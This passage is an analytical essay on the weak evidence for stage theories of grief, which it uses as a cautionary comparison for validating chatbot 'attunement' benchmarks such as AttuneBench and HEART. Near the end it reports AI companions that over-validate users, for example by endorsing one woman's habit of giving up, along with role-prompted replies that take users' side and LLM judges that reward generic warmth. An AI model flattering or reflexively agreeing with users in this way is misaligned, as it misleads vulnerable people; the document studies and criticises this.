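But if the distress is only hidden, it should appear later, which researchers can check. Of the 71 people in that study who were not depressed after one month, three had become depressed by the fourth month, and one more became depressed for the first time by the thirteenth. In another study, 94% of the 32 widows who had low distress a month after the death still had low distress two years later. Wortman and Silver found one exception. Widows who described their marriages as full of conflict showed little distress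 in the first weeks but had more trouble than other widows a year or more later.

Working through the loss didn't have the expected benefit either. Wortman and Silver followed 124 parents who had lost a baby to sudden infant death syndrome. Parents who tried hardest to make sense of the death in the first three weeks were more distressed 18 months later. This doesn't show that thinking about the death harmed them, since the most distressed parents may have been unable to think about anything else.

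Not everyone reaches acceptance, either. Parkes and a colleague interviewed people two to four years after their husband or wife had died. Among those whose spouse had died suddenly, more than 40% still agreed that it didn't feel real and that they would wake up to find it wasn't true, although the theory says disbelief is the first reaction to fade.

Later studies added evidence that distress after a loss is not inevitable. Wortman and Boerner compare six that followed bereaved people over time. Across these studies, 9% to 41% of participants had the "normal" pattern, in which distress starts high and subsides, while 26% to 78% had low distress throughout. The psychologist George Bonanno and colleagues used interviews with older married people that began up to three years before one spouse died. Of the survivors, 46% had low distress from before the death until 18 months after it, and only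 11% showed the normal pattern. Another 10% were distressed before the death and improved after it. Because the interviews began before the death, the researchers could also test the suspicion that people with low distress had never been very attached to their spouses. These people had not rated their marriages worse than other survivors had, and interviewers had not found them colder.

Low distress in these studies means a score below a cut-off, so people with low distress may still have felt some. Studies with lower cut-offs still found many people without much distress. In one of them, almost 40% of bereaved spouses had not had even two weeks of sadness. Distress also depends heavily on the kind of loss. Four months after a child's violent death, more than 80% of mothers and 60% of fathers described themselves as highly distressed. Other bereavement researchers accused Wortman and Silver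 of attacking beliefs that specialists didn't generally hold, and of misreading some of the evidence.

Even so, the claim that everyone has to go through intense distress is false. A depression questionnaire can't test the order of the stages, because it can't distinguish disbelief from yearning. Testing the order requires a separate measure of each reaction.

### The Connecticut study

Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues (2007) collected such measures for *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief*, published in JAMA, a leading medical journal. They described the theory as widely accepted and still taught in medical schools but never tested empirically, although one of them, Holly Prigerson, had helped to test it a decade earlier. In *Gender differences in complicated grief among the elderly*, Bierhals, Prigerson and colleagues (1996) compared 97 widows and widowers at different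 times after their loss and concluded that grief "may not resolve in stages". But their participants had been widowed for between five months and 37 years, so the study could not have detected any stages in the first few months.

For the 2007 study, the researchers contacted 575 people in Connecticut, found through a service for widowed people, obituaries, advertisements and a hospital chaplain's office. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, 317 people responded. The researchers then excluded about a quarter of them because of missing data, a traumatic death or complicated grief, which is unusually severe and lasting, leaving 233. The palliative-care blog Pallimed noted in *Good Grief* (2007) that 84% had lost a spouse, 71% were women and 97% were white. The results therefore mostly describe older white widows whose husbands had died of natural causes, often after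 a long illness.

Interviewers asked about disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance between one and 24 months after the death, with a single question for each. This list combines the two traditions, with disbelief in place of denial, and yearning but no bargaining. The study therefore didn't test Kübler-Ross's exact five. Answers ran from 1 (less than once a month) to 5 (several times a day). Psychiatric News, a newspaper for American psychiatrists, published these averages:

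| Reaction | 1–6 months after the death | 12–24 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 4.11 | 4.70 |
| Yearning | 3.77 | 2.64 |
| Depression | 2.29 | 1.80 |
| Disbelief | 2.27 | 1.61 |
| Anger | 1.87 | 1.55 |

Acceptance was the most frequent reaction throughout, and yearning was the most frequent negative one. Disbelief was no more frequent than depression, although the theory predicted that it would dominate at first. These results seem to count against the theory, but the reactions peaked in the order it predicted. Disbelief was highest at one month, yearning at four, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance kept rising for the whole two years.

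Both findings can be true, because how common a reaction is doesn't determine when it peaks. A shop's ice cream sales may peak in July and its bread sales in December, even if it sells more bread than ice cream every month.

To compare the peaks, the researchers put all five curves on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual way to do this is to replace a reaction's average score y in each month with

(y − lowest y) / (highest y − lowest y)

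Rescaling keeps each reaction's peak in the same month but sets its height to 1, however rare the reaction is. If the averages in the table were the curves' highest and lowest points, anger's fall of 0.32 points would look as large as yearning's fall of 1.13. A graph of the rescaled curves can therefore look like one stage replacing another, even though yearning is more frequent than the other negative reactions throughout.

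### Averages and individuals

Average ratings can show peaks even if no individual grieves in stages. Suppose three people rate their reactions on the same scale one, four and six months after a death. Each cell gives three invented ratings, from first to last.

| | Disbelief | Yearning | Depression | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Sam | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 5 |
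| Tessa | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 4, 5, 5 |
| Average | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 4.3, 4.7, 5 |

On average, disbelief peaks at one month, yearning at four and depression at six. Acceptance has the highest score throughout, and yearning is the highest of the negative responses, as in Connecticut. After rescaling, the averages at those three times are 1, 0, 0 for disbelief, 0, 1, 0 for yearning and 0, 0, 1 for depression, which would exactly fit a textbook diagram of stages. Yet nobody goes through the sequence. Ruth yearns steadily and never becomes depressed, Sam never has disbelief or depression, and Tessa becomes depressed without any earlier change in disbelief or yearning.

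Averages can also hide a real sequence. If everyone went through the stages in order but at very different speeds, each month's average would mix people in different stages and might hardly change from one month to the next.

To find out whether individuals follow the order, researchers would have to interview the same people often, starting soon after the death. The Connecticut study interviewed each person only three times over two years, according to the press release (Dana-Farber's *Study confirms normal patterns of grief, highlights yearning*), and the first interview took place 6.3 months after the death on average. All four negative reactions had peaked by then. A typical participant had at most one interview in that period, which isn't enough to show that yearning gave way to anger, so the order of the peaks must come largely from comparing different people at different times.

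Prigerson told Psychiatric News that the odds of the reactions peaking in this exact order by chance were minuscule. Five reactions can peak in 120 orders, so the odds would be 1 in 120 if every order were equally likely. But on almost any account of grief, we would expect disbelief to fade early and acceptance to grow with time. If we take those two for granted, the other three can peak in only six orders, and a result with odds of 1 in 6 is weak support for the theory.

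The averages are better evidence against the idea that acceptance comes last. In the first six months, acceptance averaged 4.11 out of 5. If as many as 30% of participants had scored 1 or 2, the average could have been at most 4.1 (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5), so at least 70% must have scored 3 or more. Most of these people therefore felt some acceptance fairly often within six months, which is hard to reconcile with a final stage reached only after anger and depression.

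A defender of the theory could still object that a single question about acceptance may not separate knowing that someone is dead from being at peace with the death, which is what Kübler-Ross meant by acceptance. The objection is fair, but it would also weaken the finding that acceptance peaked last, which supporters count in the theory's favour.

### "Confirmed" and "counter to stage theory"

The researchers and their institutions described these results in conflicting ways. In their abstract, Maciejewski and colleagues introduce the findings about disbelief with "Counter to stage theory" but conclude that they have identified "the normal stages of grief". Dana-Farber, the cancer institute where Prigerson worked, announced that the data "confirmed" the theory, but included her caution that not everyone goes through the exact sequence. Prigerson told Psychiatric News that the results "both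 confirm and disconfirm" the theory.

Journalists reported the study in conflicting ways. Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, reported that the researchers had "debunked" the theory. A year later, The Washington Diplomat's *After the Loss* (2008) told readers that the study had confirmed the stages as mostly on target. Both readings were possible because the finding about which reaction was most common counted against the theory, while the order of the peaks supported it. Neither report was based on evidence about individuals.

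Maciejewski and colleagues' practical recommendation has a similar weakness. Because the negative reactions peaked within about six months, they suggested that people who still score high after that might benefit from further evaluation. But the timing of an average peak doesn't show how many people with ordinary grief are still struggling later. In one of the studies that Wortman and Silver reviewed, 38% of widows were highly distressed after a year and 26% after two years. Evaluation might still help some of them, but showing that would require evidence about who recovers without help.

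In a letter to the journal, Bonanno and Boerner pointed out that people reported acceptance more often than any other reaction even in the earliest months, which is odd for a final stage. Replying to this and other letters, the researchers defended their single questions as among the most informative for assessing prolonged grief disorder, a later name for complicated grief. That does little to justify using the questions in this study, because the researchers had excluded people with the disorder from the sample. As Messick argued, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, so a question that is good at detecting a disorder may be poor at tracking the order of reactions in people who don't have it.

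In 2008 Prigerson and Maciejewski partly agreed with their critics and suggested that it might be more accurate to speak of "states" of grief than of stages. They noted that the negative reactions were highly correlated and that all of them declined in parallel after about four months. They wrote that disbelief, yearning, anger and sadness might be aspects of a single thing, grief.

High correlations between the reactions are a serious problem for a theory of separate stages. The theory needs discriminant evidence that the question about anger measures something other than overall grief. Without it, a one-month gap between the peaks of anger and depression may reflect the wording of the questions or chance variation in who answered them. Distinct reactions can rise and fall together, so the correlations don't prove that the reactions are the same, but anyone who wants to separate them has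 to show that they differ.

In *An examination of stage theory of grief* (2010), Holland and Neimeyer tried to repeat the findings with a more varied group. They measured the same five reactions in an ethnically diverse sample of young adults, 441 bereaved by natural causes and 173 by violent ones, and found only limited support for the stages. People approaching the second anniversary of the death tended to be more distressed and less accepting, the reverse of what a steady progression would predict. How far people had made sense of the death predicted their reactions much better than how long ago it had happened. This may be partly because the measures overlap, since a person who has made sense of a death will probably also report accepting it. Like the Connecticut study, this one related reactions to time across a group, so it can't show how many individuals went through the stages in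 order.

### Reasons to give up the stages

The bereavement researchers Stroebe, Schut and Boerner (2017) argue in *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals* that everyone, including bereaved people, should discard the stage theory. One reason is the lack of sound evidence, but they also have objections that better data would not resolve.

They object that the theory only lists reactions and doesn't explain anything, such as why anger should turn into bargaining, or why one widow recovers in months and another is still grieving after years. This objection is stronger against Kübler-Ross's five stages than against Bowlby's phases, because attachment theory at least offers a reason for yearning and protest. But it doesn't explain why the phases should come in the same order in everyone.

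They also complain that the concepts are unclear, as the list of stages shows. Anger is an emotion, while bargaining is something people do. "Depression" can mean a low mood or a clinical disorder. Acceptance may be a feeling, a belief or the end of grieving. If we can't tell when someone has moved from one stage to the next, we can't easily find evidence against the claimed order. Stroebe and colleagues also say the theory isn't useful in practice, because it doesn't help services decide who needs treatment or identify people at risk of complications.

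They think better models are available, including the dual-process model, which Stroebe and Schut developed themselves. In this model, mourners alternate between facing the loss and dealing with the demands of a changed daily life, and usually spend more time on the second as the months pass. This fits the variety of reactions to loss better than a fixed sequence does, and it could explain why someone who takes a break from grieving is not necessarily in denial. But a flexible model is harder to refute, so its fit with varied data is weaker evidence than it may seem. The model's definite predictions, such as the gradual shift towards daily life, provide a better test.

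Stroebe and colleagues are most disturbed that the theory can harm people who don't fit it. Donna Schurman, who directed a centre for grieving children and families, told The Washington Diplomat about clients who feared they were grieving wrongly because they had skipped a stage. Professionals can make the same mistake. Wortman and Silver quote a 1957 paper that recommends confronting patients with spinal injuries "gently but firmly" and forcing them into a period of depression. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence against the claim that distress is inevitable. These examples make the harm believable, but they don't show how common it is or how many mourners have found the stages comforting.

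The EKR Foundation concedes that people don't go through the five stages in order, but defends the stages as a vocabulary for reactions that may overlap, come back or never appear. Much of the evidence is compatible with this weaker claim. In *And There's Always This Great Hole Inside That Hurts* (Bennett and Bennett, 2000), older widows described the sorts of emotions that stage theories predict, but their stories contained little sign of steady progress from one to the next. A vocabulary might help a widow describe her anger, but it doesn't justify telling her that depression comes next, or that she is grieving wrongly if she doesn't become depressed.

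## Why did the stages survive the evidence, and does the comparison with AI hold?

Many people still believe the stronger claim about grief, that its stages come in a predictable order. *Examining Myths About Grief and Bereavement* (Sawyer, 2024) describes a survey in which Sawyer and his colleagues put 12 statements to 210 American mental health professionals and members of the public, including that grief can be expected to go through a predictable series of stages, from denial to acceptance. *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* (Avis, Stroebe and Schut, 2021) reports that 30% of the public and 8% of the professionals called this statement definitely true, and another 38% of each group called it probably true. The professionals were much less certain, but 46% of them still thought it was at least probably true.

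Clinicians may be less likely to use the stages unprompted than to agree with them in a survey. For *Revising ruling discourses*, McCoyd, Goldblatt Hyatt and colleagues (2023) surveyed 964 mental health clinicians and judged only 34.2% of them knowledgeable about grief. They also asked the clinicians to write about a case, and 66 of the 962 answers (about 7%) suggested continued use of the stages.

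Belief in the stages was even more common in an Italian study. Venuleo, Rollo and Nogueira (2026), in *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs*, gave nearly the same statement to 233 health and social care workers, teachers and members of the public, and 221 of them (94.8%) called it definitely or probably true. More than nine in ten agreed in each group. The interviewers recruited people through their own networks, so the figure doesn't describe Italians in general. The researchers also considered all nine of their statements false, so anyone with a habit of agreeing would have looked misinformed. That habit can't fully explain the result, though, because most participants rejected the claim that most people develop a mental disorder after a death. Living through grief apparently doesn't correct the belief, since about 95% of participants held it whether or not they had been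 through a significant loss, even though those who had were more accurate on three of the other questions.

### Textbooks and websites

Avis and colleagues summarise three reviews in which the bereavement scholar Charles Corr examined American textbooks, textbooks from other countries, and social work textbooks. Most of the books included the five stages. Many included a warning that not everyone goes through all the stages or goes through them in order, but they often left out other criticisms and presented a book about dying as a theory of loss in general. Mind Hacks' *Grief myths* (2010), a blog post, reports that E. Alison Holman and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim about grief in every nursing textbook they examined.

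Avis and colleagues searched Google in English and Dutch for help with grief. They chose the websites in 2017 and analysed the 72 that still worked in 2020. Of these, 44 presented the five stages, and half of those stated as fact that the stages exist. Only four mentioned the lack of research. Sites with Dutch addresses mentioned the stages less often (8 of 23) than sites with South African addresses (14 of 18). The reason for the difference is unknown.

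Whether the sites were uncritical depends partly on a scoring rule that the researchers invented. On scales from 0 to 12, the median scores were 0 for criticism and 3 for endorsement. But 26 of the 44 sites warned that the stages don't come in a fixed order. Avis and colleagues gave no credit for this because they thought such a warning still leads readers to expect the stages. They have a point, since 18 sites told readers both that the stages exist and that they needn't follow them rigidly. A defender of Kübler-Ross could reply that the fixed order is the theory's main fault, and would score most of the sites higher for criticism. Two of the three researchers, Stroebe and Schut, had also already called for discarding the theory, so it is safer to rely on the counts than on the scores.

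### Guesses about the appeal

Researchers have several explanations for why the stages are so popular, and most are plausible guesses. Avis and colleagues suggest that the stages bring order to a confusing time and promise a hopeful ending. The stages may also have lasted because they are easy to teach. Beckett and Dykeman (2017) note in *A Metatheory of Grief* that more flexible theories make it harder to train counsellors, though they don't claim that this is why the stages lasted. Venuleo and colleagues suggest that people may fall back on simple psychological accounts when shared mourning customs weaken. Finally, almost anyone who has lost someone can remember being angry or sad, and may take the memory as a sign that the stages are real, though it isn't evidence of a sequence.

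If people like the stages because they make grief seem orderly, those who find uncertainty hard to bear should believe in them more. Spinas tested this guess in a 2022 master's thesis, *Belief in and Personal Experience with Stage Models of Grief*, and found a correlation of about 0.18 among 122 bereaved people, which just missed statistical significance (p = .053). In a sample of this size, that result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate one, so we know little more than before.

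How the idea spread is clearer. Bernau (2024), in *The Institutionalization of Kübler-Ross’s Five-Stage Model of Death and Dying*, analysed 3,216 citations of Kübler-Ross in the New York Times and in academic publications. In Bernau's account, early scientific interest and commercial promotion carried the model into popular culture, and writers eventually applied it to subjects as varied as rent prices and COVID-19.

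The word "stages" probably makes the caveats less effective. One website in Avis and colleagues' sample argued that reactions people can skip or repeat aren't stages at all, comparing them with a caterpillar's development, in which the chrysalis can't be skipped. In 2005 Kübler-Ross and Kessler wrote that not everyone goes through all the stages or follows a prescribed order. But someone who remembers only the five names, starting with denial and ending with acceptance, will still expect a sequence.

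### Have the stages harmed anyone?

Some doctors use the stages to prescribe how patients should grieve. O’Connor and Breen interviewed 19 family doctors in Western Australia for *General Practitioners’ experiences of bereavement care and their educational support needs* (2014). One described telling patients where they were in the grieving process and what the natural outcomes were. Another thought that a widow who stayed at home reading was "still stuck right there". Some regarded grief that didn't follow the stages as abnormal, though a minority said that grief differs from person to person. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers didn't track what happened to the patients.

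There is much less evidence about how the stages affect mourners. Avis and colleagues quote two grief counsellors who had heard "horror stories" about the stages from thousands of people, but people who talk to grief counsellors are probably having a harder time than most. Spinas describes an interview study in which many bereaved people judged themselves harshly because their grief didn't match the length or intensity they expected. Those expectations could have come from many places besides the five stages.

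Spinas also asked participants about their own experiences with the stages, such as feeling guilty for not going through all of them. People with worse experiences had hardly any more grief symptoms (a correlation of about 0.06), and participants on average leaned towards disagreeing that their experience had been bad. This doesn't show that the stages are harmless, because the questions were new and not very reliable, the average participant was 28, and nearly half had lost a grandparent. A parent whose child has just died might react very differently to hearing that anger comes next. The stages have plausibly hurt some people, but nobody knows how many, or how many they have comforted.

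### What replaced the stages

In the dual process model, which Stroebe and Schut published in 1999, mourners alternate between loss-oriented coping, such as crying over photographs, and restoration-oriented coping, such as learning to do the tax return a late husband always did. Under the model, lasting trouble comes from not alternating between the two, so a widow could struggle because she only grieves or because she never lets herself grieve.

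Researchers could test this if they first defined how much movement is too little. So far the evidence is only suggestive. Avis and colleagues cite a study in which bereaved people's well-being swung back and forth instead of advancing in stages, but moods can swing without any change in how someone is coping. Beckett and Dykeman describe a 1997 study by Schut, Stroebe and others in which men benefited more from help focused on emotions, and women from help focused on problems. That would make sense if each sex gained from the kind of coping it tends to neglect. But the study appeared two years before the model, so the model can explain the result but didn't predict it.

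Researchers also use the dual process model to interpret findings that can't test it. *Beyond Self-Blame* (2026) reports that bereaved parents recalled their guilt gradually fading, though it could return with anniversaries and memories. The paper describes this as consistent with the model but acknowledges that such recollections can't establish how the guilt actually changed.

Studies of individual trajectories are stronger evidence because they classify each person before describing the group. Bonanno and colleagues used this approach to show that many widowed people had low distress throughout. But these studies mostly track overall distress, so they don't provide a new sequence to replace the old one.

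### A better measure and a continuing dispute

Other researchers have focused on identifying people who need treatment. In 2022 the American Psychiatric Association added *prolonged grief disorder* to its diagnostic manual. An adult can receive the diagnosis if, at least a year after the death, they still yearn for the person or are preoccupied with them nearly every day, and have at least three of eight other symptoms, such as disbelief or emotional numbness. The grief must also cause serious distress or interfere with daily life, and clearly exceed what the person's society, culture or religion would expect. The World Health Organization has a similar diagnosis but requires only six months.

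Prigerson and colleagues tested an earlier version of the criteria in 2009, on 291 people from the same Connecticut project as the stage study. People who met the criteria between six and twelve months after the death were more likely to have other mental disorders, suicidal thoughts and trouble with daily life in the second year. This is criterion evidence, which the five stages never had. In *Initial Validation of a Comprehensive Assessment Instrument for Bereavement-Related Grief Symptoms*, Newsom, Schut and colleagues (2016) tested a questionnaire for finding such people earlier, which covers both symptoms and the risk of complications. Their 196 participants were bereaved Scots who had sought help, so the questionnaire might work differently for people who hadn't.

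People using these measures still have to decide how many mistakes of each kind they can accept. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 bereaved people have grief that needs treatment. A lenient cut-off finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, while a strict one finds 60 and wrongly flags 27. Even with perfectly accurate figures, a psychiatrist would have to judge whether finding 20 more people who need treatment is worth giving a psychiatric label to 63 more who don't.

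Some critics object to the label itself. Venuleo and colleagues describe a tendency in Western societies to treat bereavement as a medical problem. In their survey, 72.5% of participants thought that most people need professional help with bereavement, although researchers estimate that only 10% to 20% of bereaved adults develop the disorder after a natural death. The rule about cultural norms also requires a judgement about how much grief is fitting, and the same crying could be considered excessive in one community but expected in another. Venuleo and colleagues mention widows in Hong Kong who held back their emotions for fear of disturbing their husbands' passage to the next world.

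But people may need the diagnosis to get help. Beckett and Dykeman cite a review that found counselling is more likely to work when grief is complicated, and Avis and colleagues report that it does little or nothing for people whose only problem is that they have lost someone. Australian family doctors must see signs of a mental disorder before referring a patient for subsidised therapy. One told O'Connor and Breen that you could always find some depression in a grieving patient and get the therapy covered. Someone could therefore accept all the validation studies and still oppose the diagnosis as an insult to ordinary mourners, or support it mainly because it helps patients get subsidised treatment.

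### From grief to chatbots

The chatbot team could repeat several of the mistakes made with the stages. The stages started as a description of what Kübler-Ross heard from her patients, and some doctors turned them into instructions. The team's rubric likewise describes the kind of reply the team happened to like. Once the team scores replies with it, the rubric works as an instruction, and a brisk, practical reply loses marks for lacking warmth even if that is what the user wanted.

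Kübler-Ross also extended her stages from the dying to the bereaved and the newly blind, and the EKR Foundation now promotes a "Change Curve" for change and loss more widely. The team might similarly check its judge on messages about breakups and then use it on messages from people whose parents have just died. The judge may work just as well on those messages, but the team would need new evidence to know.

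Timing also mattered, because medical schools were already teaching the theory when *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief* appeared, 38 years after Kübler-Ross's book. More than a decade later, Sawyer and colleagues still found widespread belief in the stages. If the company advertises "Attunement: 4.4 out of 7" and only later compares the score with users' experiences, it shouldn't count on a correction reaching everyone who saw the advertisement. A technical document's caveat about single replies may do no more good than the websites' warnings about the order of the stages.

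But the team can send the chatbot the same message a thousand times, or change one detail and keep the rest, while grief researchers can't repeat or alter a bereavement. The padding and swapping tests might take an afternoon, so the team has less excuse for publishing a score before testing it. Criterion evidence would take longer, because only real users can report whether they felt understood the next day. The evidence can also go out of date whenever the company replaces the chatbot or the judge, while grief probably changed much less between 1969 and 2007.

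Developers can also train a chatbot to score well on a measure. A widow might tell her doctor she is angry if he seems to expect it, but a company can change every reply its chatbot gives.

The comparison is weakest where values come in. A fixed order of grief is a claim about what happens, and repeated interviews with enough people could refute it, but Anna could keep her idea of attunement whatever users said about it. The stages also involved a value judgement, since many people took acceptance to be the healthy way for grief to end. Still, prolonged grief disorder is a closer match for attunement. Researchers found that its criteria predict later trouble, but its definition includes a judgement about what is fitting, so people who agree on the evidence can disagree about the diagnosis. Even if an attunement score passed every test the team can think of, people could disagree about it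 for the same reason.

The stage theory is also only one case, and it serves as a cautionary tale because it went wrong, so it can't tell us how often popular ideas go wrong. People relied on thermometers long before physicists could explain them, and thermometers proved reliable. The stage theory does show that most of the public, nearly half of a group of professionals and most textbooks can endorse an idea without good evidence, so an attunement score's popularity would be a poor reason to trust it. To learn whether using a measure before testing it usually ends badly, someone would have to choose a sample of measures without knowing how they turned out, such as every scale that a psychology journal published in 1985, and look up what later tests found.

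## What do evaluations of attunement measure?

Several research groups study or score attunement in AI models, but they use the word for different things. Some test what a model can work out about a person, some ask how a reply looks to an onlooker, and some record how the person felt. A chatbot could do well on one and badly on the others, so an attunement score means little unless we know which of these it measures.

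### One word for several things

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read a conversation that someone had with another chatbot and work out what the person felt and which replies they preferred. The benchmark *HEART* (2026) scores a reply's attunement by whether it tracks the details and emotional signals in the conversation or only offers generic reassurance. This is close to the chatbot team's own definition. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), a reply is "attuned" if its tone and wording suit the user's emotion. For example, when a user is disappointed that her boyfriend has cancelled a day out, a reply telling her to stay positive and take up a hobby fails.

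In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) prompted an AI counsellor to be attuned. Their 20 participants talked to the counsellor in virtual reality. The attuned version had instructions to validate, reassure and refer back to what the person had said, while the neutral version kept to the task. Participants rated the attuned version as more empathic. But on three questions that checked how attuned it seemed, it averaged only 12.0, the midpoint of a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 10.2 for the neutral version.

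For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. They use "hyper-attunement" to describe a pattern in which companions made users feel seen and understood, partly by validating them too much. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that backing away was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust it more.

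*Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) contrasts attunement with the active listening and parroting that designers rely on. One alternative it raises is a chatbot that listens without openly showing it. The team's rubric rewards recognising the emotion, so replies from such a chatbot would lose marks.

A single reply can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a user is relieved that her cruel father has died, and the chatbot answers, "You must be heartbroken, and that's completely understandable." The reply validates and reassures her, as the virtual counsellor's instructions required, but it misreads her feelings, so it should fail *HEART*'s test. The model might still do well on AttuneBench, whose main score doesn't depend on the replies a model writes itself. Anna would recognise her idea of reflecting feelings in the virtual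 counsellor, while Ben would prefer a measure of how well a model predicts preferences.

### How AttuneBench works

Lubrano and colleagues had 11 American adults hold 200 conversations with chatbots, on topics drawn at random from a list of 50 that included pets, debt and breakups. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges, and participants didn't know which of eight chatbots they were talking to. Before and after, they rated their mood on the 20 words of PANAS, the mood questionnaire that leaves out joy and sadness. They could also mark any turn at which their mood shifted. Then they went back through the conversation, and for every turn they did the following:

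1. They answered at least ten yes/no questions about the chatbot's reply, such as whether it gave advice before asking any clarifying questions. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have wanted.
2. The chatbot used these answers to write a second reply.
3. The participant wrote an ideal reply of their own.
4. The participant compared the three replies in pairs and chose the better one each time.

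Eleven newer models then went through the same conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers. The main score is

Composite = 100 × (0.24E + 0.49V + 0.27H)

E averages two measures of how well the model names the participant's emotions. V averages its accuracy in identifying what the chatbot's reply did, what the participant wanted it to do, and which reply the participant preferred. H covers the conversation as a whole, including the participant's final mood and their ratings of the chatbot. Each model also drafts its own replies, which an LLM judge scores, but those scores don't count towards the composite and correlate only weakly with everything else.

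The composites ran from 50.1 for Grok 4 to 54.3 for Opus 4.6. The parts look very different:

| What the model predicts | Share of composite | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, with credit for near misses | 12% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
| What the participant wanted a reply to do | 16% | Mistral Large | Opus 4.7 |
| Which reply the participant preferred | 16% | Opus 4.7 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
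| How the participant rated the chatbot's emotional intelligence | 9% | Qwen 2.5 72B | Sonnet 4.6 |

Three models come first on one test and last on another. Averaging the scores hides this, and the overall ranking depends on how each test is weighted. Opus 4.7 predicted the preferred reply 64.6% of the time, and its lead over a coin toss is worth about 2.4 points on the composite. It scored 0.767 on identifying what participants wanted a reply to do, while Mistral Large scored 0.827, a gap worth only 1.0 point. Opus 4.7 would rank much lower if this second test carried most of the weight. Lubrano and colleagues gave emotion labels less weight, noting that one of the two emotion measures hardly separates the models. That is a sensible statistical reason, but it is unrelated to how much recognising an emotion matters to the user. They also warn that no single number can describe how well a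 model handles an emotional conversation.

Small technical problems could also change the composite score. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored zero or almost zero when asked what had felt off in conversations that participants rated poorly. Scores that low may reflect how the models answered the question more than what they understood. The question can contribute up to 2.25 points to a composite score, and only 4.2 points separate first place from last.

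### Two tests that ought to agree

The second and third rows of the table both concern what the participant wanted, so a model that is good at one should be good at the other. But across conversations, the two scores correlate at about −0.10. The tests therefore lack convergent evidence, and at least one of them must be measuring something besides knowledge of the participant.

The yes/no questions may partly reward knowing what people usually want. One asks whether the emotional tone was appropriate for the moment, which almost everyone would want. The comparison of replies has a different weakness because the participant wrote one of the three. If people tend to prefer their own words, a model could do well by spotting the human-written reply, without understanding the person. Five of the 11 models produced rankings that correlated negatively with the participants' own, as we would expect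 if those models favoured polished AI prose. The researchers could test for this weakness by scoring only the comparisons between the two chatbot replies.

The emotion labels also have gaps. PANAS has no word for relief, so the woman with the cruel father would have to choose a word like "strong" or "guilty", and even a model that understood her perfectly would have to guess which one she chose. All 11 models were worse at tracking the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis (averaging 0.202, against 0.310 for other participants). Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the PANAS words suit those participants less well.

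### What 11 people can support

Each participant contributed about 18 conversations on average, and conversations with the same person are likely to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of conversations, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between two conversations with the same person. If ρ were 0.2 (an invented value), the 200 conversations would give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The published error bars treat all 200 as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

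Lubrano and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each participant, and Opus best predicted the preferred replies of seven of the 11. Even if the 11 had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with Opus leading for about 35% to 85% of people. The researchers instead picked them from a pool of applicants. The replies the participants judged came from older chatbots such as GPT-4o.

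A sample this small is enough to show that a model can be good at one kind of prediction and bad at another, but not to determine which model best understands a company's customers. The finding about diagnoses compares five people with six, so one or two unusual participants could account for much of it.

### Judging replies from outside

*HEART* starts with 300 emotional support conversations that stop just before the supporter's next message. In 20 of them, the person seeking support is angry, sceptical or resists help. Three people (from a pool of 12) and 16 models each wrote the next message, and judges compared these in pairs without knowing who had written which. Human judges simply chose the reply that continued the conversation in a more natural and empathic way. LLM judges also compared the replies on five axes:

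- human alignment, or whether the reply sounds like a thoughtful person
- empathic responsiveness, or whether it acknowledges and validates feelings
- attunement
- resonance, or whether it moves the conversation forward
- task-following, or whether it respects limits and addresses the person's goals

When human judges compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The people used a wider range of strategies than the models, which relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. In the 20 difficult conversations, the leading models only matched the average person, though 20 is too few to be sure. Hippocratic AI, one of the organisations that developed the benchmark, makes the model that came second.

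The human judges never saw the five axes, so the attunement scores come from LLM judges. When the LLM judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm replies that would fit almost any situation, which are the replies the attunement axis is supposed to mark down.

It is also unclear whether the attunement axis measures anything the other axes don't. Across the 18 entries on the published leaderboard, attunement correlates at about 0.91 with empathic responsiveness. Good models may be good at both. But the same judge scores all five axes from the same two replies, so a reply that makes a good first impression may get credit on every axis, which psychologists call a halo effect. In AttuneBench, where each prediction has its own answer key, scores on the different parts barely correlate. Whether attunement looks like one quality or several may therefore depend on how researchers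 collect the scores. Having separate judges score attunement and empathy would show how much of the 0.91 correlation comes from the halo effect.

### When agreement passes for attunement

Suppose a user writes, "My sister didn't come to Dad's funeral. She never cared about him." A chatbot can soothe the user ("That must have hurt, on a day when you needed her"), reframe the sister's absence ("Some people stay away because they can't face it"), or endorse the user's view ("You're right, she obviously never cared").

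Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) built a measure on this distinction in *What Users Cannot See*. They took 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Two LLM judges scored the replies for nine behaviours, and a factor analysis grouped these into soothing, reframing and endorsing. Endorsing was almost unrelated to soothing (a correlation of 0.04), so how comforting a reply is barely predicts whether it takes the user's side. Both roles made the replies more soothing than the default, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. But the friend replies endorsed more than the default (by 0.21), while the therapist replies endorsed less (by 0.10).

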